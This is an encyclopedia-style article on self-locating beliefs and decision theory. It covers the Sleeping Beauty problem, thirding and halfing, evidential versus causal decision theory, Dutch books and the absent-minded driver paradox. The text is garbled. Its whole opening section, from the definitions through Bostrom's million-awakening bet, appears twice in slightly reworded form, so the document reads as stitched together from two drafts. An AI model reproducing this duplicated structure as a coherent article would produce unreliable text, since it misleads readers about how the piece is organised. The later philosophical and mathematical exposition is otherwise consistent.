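# Evidential decision theory and self-locating beliefs in copied or forgetful agents

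## Self-locating beliefs, two decision theories and the sure-loss test

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, such as "It is Tuesday" or "I am the second of two copies". A belief about what the world is like, such as "the coin landed tails", is not self-locating. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, on which an agent picks the act with the best expected outcome given that the agent performs it. Both topics matter for agents that forget what they have done or that exist in several copies. Such an agent may not know which of several positions it occupies, and it has good reason to think that it does the same thing in all of them. It needs one rule for how strongly to believe that it is in each position and another for choosing. Work in philosophy and game theory since the late 1990s suggests that one cannot judge either rule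 alone, because a way of forming beliefs that serves an agent well under one decision theory can lose it money under another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells the philosopher John Perry's classic illustration of a self-locating belief. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is in. Philosophers represent his state of mind with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual at one time marked in it.

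Some doubts about one's identity are ordinary doubts about the world and don't need this apparatus. Briggs (2009) points out in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that if Lingens is sure that exactly one person is lost in the library, his doubt about whether that person is Lingens or somebody else is of this ordinary kind. The hard cases are those in which a single possible world contains two or more positions that fit everything the agent knows.

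### Sleeping Beauty, woken twice or copied

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) poses the case that most of the later argument is about. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and use a fair coin to decide how often to wake her. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that returns her beliefs to their state on Sunday night, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole arrangement in advance. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should she have that the coin lands heads?

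Robert Stalnaker, who had seen similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, gave the puzzle its name. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already published a version in 1997, in a paper on imperfect recall, the game theorists' term for decision problems in which the agent loses information it once had. Elga notes that the drug is not needed, since the problem arises for anyone who believes that the arrangement is as described.

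Copying can replace forgetting in the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a version called "Beauty and Doppelganger", in which the researchers wake Beauty on Monday only. If the coin lands tails, they also create a second person with the same apparent memories and wake her on Tuesday, to experiences that feel the same as Beauty's. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a starker variant, the incubator, which has no original Beauty. A coin toss determines whether one or two copies are created, in separate but identical rooms.

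All these versions have one position on heads and two on tails, with the same evidence at every position and a prior probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin. The main rules for self-locating belief use only the prior probabilities and the number of positions of various kinds, so they give the same answers whether the second position belongs to a later Beauty or to a duplicate. Bostrom shows that Elga's argument carries over step by step.

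Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, whose dissent Bostrom records, hold that duplicating a person differs fundamentally from duplicating an awakening. Armstrong is concerned about motives. A woman who wakes twice usually cares about her own bank balance on both days, while a newly made copy may not care about the other copy at all. Arguments about gains and losses therefore apply to the copied version only if the copies value each other's payoffs, as they would if all winnings were pooled.

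### One third or one half

Elga's argument for 1/3 starts with the three positions Beauty might be in: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, and Tuesday with tails. Suppose she wakes and learns that the coin landed tails. She should then divide her belief equally between Monday and Tuesday, because the two days feel the same to her and the same facts about the world hold on both. So the two tails positions have equal credence even before she learns this.

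If she instead learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night instead of Sunday, and the timing should make no difference to her. Her credence should therefore be the same as for a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. This makes Monday with heads as credible as Monday with tails, so all three positions are equally credible. Since their credences sum to 1, her credence in heads before she learns the day is 1/3.

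Beauty seems to learn nothing when she wakes. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake, and waking rules out no possible world. Elga accepts this but still argues that her credence in heads should change. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and zero on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is a weighted average of the two, so it is below 1/2 if she gives Tuesday any weight.

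David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, its value on Sunday, because she already knew that she would wake and so has gained no new evidence. He kept Elga's first step, which leaves 1/4 for each of the tails positions. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and rescales her remaining credences, which raises her credence in heads to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Lewis thus gave up Elga's second step, since his Beauty has credence 2/3 that a fair coin, still to be tossed, will land heads. He defended the rise by saying that she has gained evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom finds this hard to reconcile with the first half of the argument. If news of one's place in time can bear on the coin, Lewis needs to explain why the news "I am now inside the experiment" does not.

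Bostrom challenges both answers with a case in which tails brings a million further awakenings. Elga's reasoning then gives heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002 on waking, which makes Beauty remarkably confident that a fair coin landed tails. Lewis's reasoning keeps her credence in heads at 1/2 on waking, but makes her almost certain of heads when she learns that it is Monday. In a companion case, she is offered a bet that wins her $1,000 if ten tosses all land heads. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and goes through the million extra awakenings. Lewis's rule puts her Monday credence in ten heads at about 99.8 per cent, so she takes the bet, though I doubt that many people would.

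## Self-locating beliefs, two decision theories and the sure-loss test

Self-locating beliefs, such as "it is Tuesday" or "I am the second of two copies", are beliefs about who, where or when one is. They differ from beliefs about what the world is like, such as "the coin landed tails". Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on performing it. Both topics matter for agents that forget what they have done or exist in several copies. Such an agent may not know which of several positions it occupies, and it has good reason to think that whatever it does in one it also does in the others. It needs one rule for how strongly to believe that it is in each position and another for choosing what to do. Work in philosophy and game theory since the late 1990s suggests that one cannot judge either rule alone, because a way of forming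 beliefs that works well with one decision theory can lose money with the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells the philosopher John Perry's classic example of a self-locating belief. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, but still does not know that he is Lingens or which aisle he is standing in. Philosophers represent his state of mind with centred worlds, each consisting of a possible world and a position in it (one individual at one time).

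Some doubts about one's identity don't need this apparatus. Briggs (2009) points out in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that if Lingens is sure that exactly one person is lost in the library, his doubt about whether that person is Lingens or somebody else is ordinary doubt about the world. The hard cases are those in which a single possible world contains two or more positions that fit everything the agent knows.

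### Sleeping Beauty, woken twice or copied

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) posed the case that most of the later argument is about. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and use a fair coin to decide how often to wake her. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that returns her beliefs to their state on Sunday night. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) should she have that the coin lands heads?

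Robert Stalnaker, who had seen similar cases in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, named the puzzle. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already published a version in 1997, in a paper on imperfect recall, the game theorists' term for decision problems in which the agent loses information it once had. Elga notes that the drug isn't needed, because the problem arises for anyone who believes they are in this kind of arrangement.

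Copying can replace forgetting in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In a version that Bostrom (2006) calls "Beauty and Doppelganger" in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, the researchers wake Beauty on Monday only. If the coin lands tails, they also create a second person, who wakes on Tuesday with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel just the same. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes a variant called the incubator, which has no original Beauty. The coin determines whether one or two copies are created, in separate but identical rooms.

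All these versions have one position on heads and two on tails, the same evidence in every position, and a prior probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin. The main rules for self-locating belief use only prior probabilities and counts of positions, so they give the same answers whether the second tails position belongs to a later Beauty or to a duplicate. Bostrom shows that Elga's argument carries over step by step.

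Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, whose dissent Bostrom records, hold that duplicating a person differs fundamentally from duplicating an awakening. Armstrong raises a separate concern about motives. A woman who wakes twice usually cares about her bank balance on both days, but a newly made copy may not care about the other copy at all. Arguments about gains and losses therefore carry over to the copied version only if the copies value each other's payoffs, as they would if they pooled all winnings.

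### One third or one half

Elga's argument for 1/3 begins with the three positions Beauty could be in when she wakes: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, and Tuesday with tails. Suppose she wakes and learns that the coin landed tails. She then knows that it is either Monday or Tuesday. The two days feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold on both, so she should divide her belief equally between them. It follows that she should also give the two tails positions equal credence before she learns how the coin landed.

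Now suppose instead that she learns it is Monday. The researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night rather than Sunday, and the timing should make no difference to her. Her credence in heads should therefore be 1/2, as for any fair coin not yet tossed. This makes Monday with heads as credible as Monday with tails. All three positions are therefore equally credible before she learns the day, and since their credences sum to 1, heads gets 1/3.

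Beauty seems to learn nothing when she wakes. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake, and waking rules out no possible world. Elga accepts this but argues that her credence should still change. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 if she supposes it is Monday and zero if she supposes it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is a weighted average of the two, so it must be below 1/2 if she gives Tuesday any weight.

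David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, its value on Sunday, because she already knew that she would wake and so has no new evidence. He kept Elga's first step, which leaves 1/4 for each of the tails positions. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and rescales the rest, which raises her credence in heads to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Lewis thus gave up Elga's second step, since his Beauty believes to degree 2/3 that a fair coin, still to be tossed, will land heads. He defended the rise by saying that she has gained evidence about the future, namely that she is not now in it. Bostrom finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim that she gains no evidence on waking. If news of one's place in time can bear on the coin, Lewis must explain why the news "I am now inside the experiment" does not.

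Bostrom tests both answers with a case in which tails leads to a million further awakenings. Elga's reasoning then gives Beauty a credence in heads of 1 in 1,000,002 on waking, which makes her remarkably confident that a fair coin landed tails. Lewis's reasoning keeps her credence at 1/2 on waking, but makes her almost certain of heads once she learns that it is Monday. In a companion case, she wins $1,000 if ten tosses all land heads, and otherwise loses $100,000 and goes through the million extra awakenings. Lewis's reasoning puts her Monday credence in ten heads at about 99.8 per cent, so she takes the bet, which looks crazy.

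Bostrom proposes a credence in heads of 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday. This view is called double-halfing, and the table compares it with the other two. The middle column gives the credence in each of the two tails positions, and every other entry is a credence in heads.

| View | Heads, on waking | Each tails position, on waking | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
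|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An obvious problem with double-halfing is that it violates conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Its waking credences match Lewis's, and conditionalizing them on its being Monday means striking out the excluded possibilities and rescaling the rest, which is how Lewis reached 2/3. Bostrom answers that a Beauty who knows it is Monday is in a different position from the Beauty who woke a moment earlier without knowing the day, so the later one is not just deleting an option from the earlier one's list. Briggs argues more generally that someone who believes it is noon and then sees the clock at 12:01 has learned something that contradicts her old belief, and conditionalization gives no guidance about evidence to which she had assigned probability zero.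 If the rule already fails in such an ordinary case, its failure in Beauty's case is less alarming.

Thirders also argue from frequency, since about a third of all awakenings follow heads when the experiment is repeated many times. But repetition changes the problem, which weakens the argument. If Beauty goes through the experiment twice and cannot tell which run she is in, Bostrom's rule gives a credence of 5/12 that the current run is a heads run, and this credence approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. A double-halfer can agree with the thirder about a long series and still assign heads a credence of 1/2 in a single run.

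The dispute continues. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, argues that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, but that she maximizes the expected accuracy of her beliefs by keeping her credence at 1/2. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies with a case in which Beauty dreams. Her credence in heads is 1/2 during the dream and drops below 1/2 when she updates on the fact that somebody has woken her today, by principles that Lewisian halfers accept.

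### The rules in general form

To apply these views beyond one coin, let P(W) be the prior probability of a possible world W, and let N(W) be the number of positions in W that fit the agent's evidence. Thirding weights each world by both:

Cr(W) = P(W) × N(W) ÷ [the sum of P(V) × N(V) over all worlds V]

When Beauty wakes, heads has weight 1/2 × 1 and tails has weight 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Once she learns that it is Monday, only one position in each world fits her evidence, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

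Double-halfing uses the count only to ask whether it is zero. Let F(W) be 1 if W contains at least one fitting position and 0 if it contains none:

Cr(W) = P(W) × F(W) ÷ [the sum of P(V) × F(V) over all worlds V]

Briggs calls these the Thirder Rule and the Halfer Rule. A case with three outcomes shows the difference more fully than a coin toss. Suppose a fair spinner decides whether the researchers wake Beauty never, once or twice. When she wakes, both rules eliminate the first outcome. The double-halfer keeps the other two in their original ratio, at 1/2 each. The thirder gives 1/3 to one waking and 2/3 to two. Neither rule determines how she should divide her belief among the positions within one world, so both camps usually use Elga's principle of equal shares for that.

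Much of the literature states the same rules in terms of observers. These may be momentary, so that one person's two awakenings count as two observers. Armstrong defines the self-indication assumption (SIA) as reasoning as if one were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, given what one knows. In Beauty's case this is thirding. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one takes the ordinary probability of each world as given and reasons as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in that world and belong to a chosen set, the reference class.

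Lewis and the double-halfers use different reference classes. SSA gives world W a weight of P(W) × N(W) ÷ R(W), where R(W) is the number of class members in W and N(W) is the number of those that fit Beauty's evidence. If the class consists of every awakening in the experiment, all its members fit her evidence when she wakes, so heads stays at 1/2. When she learns that it is Monday, the single heads awakening still fits, but only one of the two tails awakenings does. The weights are then 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, and the probability of heads rises to Lewis's 2/3. Double-halfing is SSA with the minimal reference class, which contains only the positions that share her exact evidence, including the knowledge that it is Monday. N(W) and R(W) are then equal in every world consistent with her evidence, so heads stays at 1/2.

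Widening the class has the opposite effect. If it includes a thousand bystanders who exist on both heads and tails, Beauty's credence in heads on waking is about 0.334, almost the thirder's figure. Whether SSA agrees with the halfer therefore depends on the class. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, groups SIA with SSA under the widest class, because on both views the number of positions that fit one's evidence can shift one's belief about the world. It contrasts them with SSA under the minimal class, where a world loses credence only if it contains no such position.

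### Choosing by evidence and choosing by effects

Evidential decision theory has a rival in causal decision theory (CDT), which directs an agent to choose the act whose effects are expected to be best while holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. To write both as formulas, let K range over complete hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's act, and let V(K, a) be the value of doing a if K is true:

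EDT: value of a = the sum over K of Cr(K given a) × V(K, a)

CDT: value of a = the sum over K of Cr(K) × V(K, a)

Evidential and causal reasoners differ in the first factor, because only the evidential reasoner treats the act as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Isaacs and Levinstein describe its usual form in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential sum for taking only the opaque box is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and the sum for taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so the evidential reasoner takes one box. In the causal sum, the million is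 there with some probability p that the choice cannot alter. Taking both is therefore better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so the causal reasoner takes both boxes.

A third standard of choice is the ex ante optimal policy, the plan with the highest expected payoff as judged before the situation begins. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, observe that in Newcomb's problem this plan is to take one box. They add that self-locating belief could change causal decision theory's verdict, because if the predictor simulates the agent, the agent may be the simulation, and its choice may cause the predictor to fill the box.

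When copies decide alike, one copy's choice is evidence of what the others choose but does not cause it, just as the agent's choice is evidence of the predictor's prediction without causing it. A Beauty who wakes can be fairly sure that she chooses the same way at any other awakening. According to Armstrong, she disregards that other decision under CDT, because she does not cause it, but takes it into account under EDT.

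This matters because tails brings two decisions and heads only one. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can accept a bet that wins h dollars on heads and loses t dollars on tails. A causal Beauty treats the other awakening's bet as settled, so it cancels out when she compares accepting with refusing. She accepts if

Cr(heads) × h > Cr(tails) × t

An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts now she accepts both times on tails, and so loses 2t. She accepts if

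Cr(heads) × h > Cr(tails) × 2t

Briggs works through calculations of this kind and states their assumptions: Beauty is certain that she bets the same way at both awakenings, and her choice tells her nothing about the coin. Briggs concludes that credence and betting odds can differ. An observer who sees only which bets Beauty takes cannot infer her credence without also knowing how she decides.

### Dutch books and the ban on deception

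The usual test of a way of forming beliefs and making choices is whether a bookmaker could exploit an agent who follows it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though a fully informed agent would find each one acceptable when offered. The test has force because of that guarantee. Any reasonable bet can lose, but an agent open to a Dutch book can work out in advance that the bets it will accept will leave it poorer whatever happens.

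"Fully informed" means informed of the terms on which the bookmaker will offer the bets. In an example from Briggs, someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and will pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, or for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her the rain ticket only when it will stay dry, and the other ticket only when it will rain, wins every time. Her beliefs are not at fault, since she would have refused either ticket if she had known the scheme.

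In Beauty's case this condition is easy to break by accident. If the bookmaker comes only on Monday and Beauty knows it, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she should bet using her credences given that it is Monday. If she wrongly expects a visit at every awakening, the bookmaker profits from her mistake about the terms. Bostrom requires that the bookmaker have no information that Beauty lacks. Briggs thinks this misses the point, because a bookmaker could deceive her unintentionally, and asks instead whether the offers match what she expects. The cleanest arrangement is to make the same offer at every awakening and to tell her so on Sunday.

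Even a fair Dutch book does not establish what has gone wrong. Briggs argues elsewhere in the same work that some of these betting schemes reveal incoherent beliefs, while others reveal only an agent's justified distrust of her own later judgement, as when she expects to lose her memory. Beauty does expect to lose her memory, but if some combination of belief and choice avoids the betting loss in the same circumstances, the drug alone cannot explain that loss.

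### Four pairings

The two rules for belief and the two decision theories form four pairings. For each pairing, the inequalities for the repeated bet determine a price, which is the smallest win on heads that Beauty demands for each dollar she would lose at a tails awakening. The right price, judged on Sunday, is $2, because she loses the dollar twice if the coin lands tails.

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
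|---|---|---|
| Thirding (SIA) | $2: safe | $4: exploitable |
| Double-halfing (SSA, minimal class) | $1: exploitable | $2: safe |

The causal thirder counts the second tails awakening in her beliefs, and the evidential double-halfer counts it in her decision. An evidential thirder counts it in both. *Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this double counting and expresses the result as betting odds of 4 to 1. The evidential thirder turns down a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 at each tails awakening, although on Sunday she would value it at a gain of 50 cents. A causal halfer counts the extra awakening in neither her beliefs nor her decision. She accepts a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 at each tails awakening, although on Sunday she would value it at a loss of 50 cents. A bookmaker can turn either mismatch into a certain loss by adding a suitable bet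 on Sunday.

The table has no separate row for Lewis's view. A Lewisian halfer bets like a double-halfer on waking, but when she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes 2/3. This exposes her to a sure loss under either decision theory, because at that point she has only one decision to make in each world.

The safe pairings, then, are evidential decision theory with double-halfing and causal decision theory with thirding. Briggs proves that neither is open to a Dutch book under the stated assumptions. In game theory, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study more general forms of both pairings as alternatives to ex ante optimality. However, Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in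 which evidential reasoners face a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders, because a choice in one situation is evidence about choices in situations where the agent's information is different but symmetric.

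## The absent-minded driver (from 1997)

In the absent-minded driver problem, which started the debate in game theory, the agent's own choice determines whether he faces a second decision, whereas nothing Sleeping Beauty does changes how many times she wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows it. At an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

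An information set is a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart. Most forgetful agents in game theory forget something they learned but pass through each information set at most once. The driver can pass through the same information set twice in a single trip, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Imperfect recall need not involve a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow one set of instructions.

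### The best plan and the urge to drop it

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so his plan must give the same instruction for both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. Since he expects to continue at both exits, when he reaches one he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2, so he wants to change his plan, although he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. But if he would also have exited at any earlier exit, this one must be the first, and he should continue.

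Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a conflict between two principles. A person who has chosen the best plan should not need to reconsider it unless his information or his preferences change. A person should also maximise his expected payoff at every moment, given what he then believes.

A coin improves the driver's prospects without removing the conflict. Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit he reaches, with a fresh toss each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p², so in the bar the plan is worth

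4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 5/4 for tossing a fair coin. Randomising helps because the driver must do different things at the two exits to get home, and a fixed instruction produces the same action at both. Isbell had already shown that randomising never beats the best fixed plan in problems without absentmindedness.

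Now put the driver at an exit, with credence a that it is the first. If he can reset p for this exit and for any later one, his expected payoff is

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p)

The second term covers the case in which he is already at the second exit, where he gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein use long-run frequencies to set a. A driver who repeats the trip with p = 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first exit. With a = 3/5, keeping p = 2/3 is worth 8/5, while switching to p = 1/3 is worth 9/5, so he now wants to exit with twice the probability he planned.

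This frequency rule is thirding, and in general it gives the first exit a credence of 1/(1 + p). In the same paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule they called Z-consistency, which keeps the probability each complete trip had in the bar and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip. Here this rule is double-halfing, and it gives the first exit a credence of 1 − p/2, or 2/3 under the best plan. They had no firm view about which rule was right, and thought that the paradox arose under both.

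### Changing only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. They object to letting him reset p for both exits at once. When he is at one exit, he can determine what he does there "and not at the other intersection", because he isn't at the other one. He also knows that he follows the same reasoning at both exits. The right test of a plan is therefore whether he has any reason to depart from it at one exit if he expects to follow it at the other.

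To apply the test, let c be the probability of continuing that he expects of himself elsewhere and b the probability he is choosing now. With thirding, he is at the first exit with credence 1/(1 + c), where b is worth b(4 − 3c). He is at the second with credence c/(1 + c), where it is worth 4 − 3b. Together these give

(4b + 4c − 6bc) ÷ (1 + c)

If c is below 2/3, this rises with b, so he should continue for certain. If c is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. At 2/3, every value of b is worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The plan he chose in the bar is therefore the only one that passes the test.

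Piccione and Rubinstein had included this approach in their own paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, and proved that every optimal plan passes the test in any problem of this kind. They were less sure it was the right theory of how a forgetful person decides. Neither side mentioned evidential or causal decision theory. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, identified the calculation that holds c fixed as causal, and the one that resets both exits together as implicitly evidential. On that reading, Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver is a causal thirder.

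The driver's valuation of the trip still looks odd. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed in the same debate that he values it at 4/3 in the bar and at more than that as soon as he reaches an exit, even though he was certain to reach one. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) explains a similar change with a lottery ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 with probability 1/4. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection gains $5 on average, because he holds two tickets whenever he wins and often only one when he loses.

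The driver's 8/5 makes sense in the same way, as a price for something traded at every exit. Suppose that at each exit he can buy a claim that pays whatever the trip turns out to be worth. Under the best plan he buys 5/3 claims on average, since he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. All the trips with a positive payoff pass both exits, so his claims pay 2 × 4/3, or 8/3, on average. Dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives a break-even price of 8/5. (This arithmetic is original, not from the 1997 papers.)

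Schwarz's unpublished draft *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) raises a more troublesome objection. If the driver is certain that he uses the 2/3 coin, he is indifferent between all coins, so it is unclear why he should be certain that he picks that one. The 2015 paper allows for a driver who is still undecided, and counts any state of mind in which his expected probability of continuing is 2/3 as a stable solution. That answers the worry about stability, but it doesn't explain how he comes to toss the right coin.

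The draft also mistakenly claims that the test has no solution if there is a second motel at the first exit, so that exiting there has a payoff of 1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, the slope in b is proportional to 3 − 6c, which is zero at c = 1/2, and c = 1/2 is also the best plan.

### Rival readings in the 1997 debate

The journal that published the problem printed several responses alongside it. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that in a well-formed decision problem, two decision points on the same path never belong to the same information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, both continue with probability 2/3.

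There is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The payoff is 4 if the continuing agent comes first and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. No plan available to the original driver has an expected payoff that high. In their reply to the responses, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) cite this as evidence that Gilboa has changed the problem.

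Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, asks how a later self could learn that the plan has changed. An agent who sees no departure from the plan will assume there was none and carry on. Someone reconsidering at an exit can therefore change what he does now and what he will do in situations the old plan would never have reached, but not what he will do at later points the plan does reach. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with the example of an officer in the field who may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. Whether new instructions can reach a later self depends on the case.

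Halpern supposed that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first exit. The driver's calculation is then the same as the one he made in the bar. But Piccione and Rubinstein saw no reason why a driver should infer that he is at the first exit when he wants to change his plan, yet infer nothing when he wants to keep it.

All these proposals give 2/3. Bart Lipman described a different approach, in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks now will govern both this exit and any later one. The only strategy consistent with that assumption is to exit with probability 5/9, a figure already in the original paper. Lipman also objected to the idea that there is one true way to model what a forgetful agent perceives, and Piccione and Rubinstein agreed. They argued that if it is mysterious for a driver to control his later choice, it is just as mysterious for him to regard his present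 choice as no evidence about a later one made in identical circumstances.

Piccione and Rubinstein also offered a variant of the paradox as a test. A computer program chooses the driver's action at each exit. The driver can type Y to accept the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability at this exit and any later one. They suggested that a rational program should always earn a Y. A program that continues with probability 2/3 fails this test, because a driver who believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit prefers to replace it with one that continues with probability 1/3. As before, his expected payoff is 9/5 if he switches and 8/5 if he doesn't. Only a program that exits with probability 5/9 always earns a Y. Piccione and Rubinstein did not conclude that 5/9 is the right answer, since it is easy to devise another test that 5/9 fails. They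 took this as further evidence that the model is open to more than one interpretation.

The test also changes the problem, because the replacement program is a form of memory. Once the driver can type N, always typing Y is no longer the best plan, even when he is planning in the bar. If he types N with probability 1/4 whenever the program asks him, his expected payoff is 1.375, which is more than 4/3. This calculation is also original. So wanting to type N at an exit does not show that he has abandoned the best plan for the problem he now faces.

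### Evidential drivers

An evidential driver treats his present choice as evidence of what he does at both exits. When he has no coin to randomize his choice, exiting means he must be at the first exit and gets 0, while continuing means he continues at both exits and gets 1. He therefore continues, whichever rule he uses for his beliefs about which exit he is at, and there is no paradox.

If the driver uses a coin to decide, his rule for beliefs matters. Every trip passes at least one exit, so for a double-halfer, reaching an exit rules out no trip and leaves their probabilities unchanged. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he has credence 1 − p in the trip that ends at the first exit, p(1 − p) in the trip home and p² in the trip to the motel. How he divides his credence in a longer trip between its two exits makes no difference, because the payoff is the same at both. His expected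 payoff is 4p − 3p², the same as he calculated in the bar, so he continues with probability 2/3. A Lewisian halfer agrees with him, since the driver never learns which exit he has reached.

Schwarz works this out in the 2008 draft and concludes that the paradox depends on thirding. The formula that gave the driver a reason to change his plan assumes that, if he is at the first exit, his coin sends him onward with probability p. Suppose instead that the driver is a halfer and the coin is fair. He gives credence 1/2 to the trip that ends at the first exit and divides the other 1/2 equally between the two exits of the longer trip. Given that he is at the first exit, his credence that he continues is then 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. For a coin that sends him onward with probability p, it is p/(2 − p).

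This is a real drawback of halfing. The driver knows that the coin is fair and has not yet seen it land, but he does not expect it to behave like a fair coin. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis* recasts the case so that the researchers toss Beauty's coin on Monday and, if it lands tails, again on Tuesday. As a halfer, she has credence 3/8 that today's toss lands tails, which is the sum of 1/4 that today is Monday and the toss lands tails and 1/8 that today is Tuesday and the toss lands tails.

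An evidential thirder gives double weight to the trips that pass two exits. His expected payoff is

2(4p − 3p²) ÷ (1 + p)

The numerator is twice the plan's value as judged in the bar. The denominator is the average number of exits he reaches, which is smaller the more likely he is to exit, so dividing by it favours exiting. The maximum is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. He values this plan at about 1.67 when he is at an exit, but at only about 1.28 in the bar. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, gives this formula in an appendix, while arguing that the driver only appears to be in danger of going back on his plan.

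Piccione and Rubinstein used a different calculation, in which the driver's choice of p applies at both exits but his credence about where he is stays fixed. Schwarz regards this as an oversight, because for an evidential reasoner the choice is also evidence about whether he has already passed an exit. If the driver's credence is fixed by an expected probability c, the best p is 2/3 − c/2. A driver who expects 2/3 therefore prefers 1/3. If he then expects 1/3, he prefers 1/2, and after that 5/12. These values converge to 4/9, the only value he would choose if he expected it. This is Lipman's solution, in which the driver exits with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, so the half-evidential thirder does worse than the fully evidential one.

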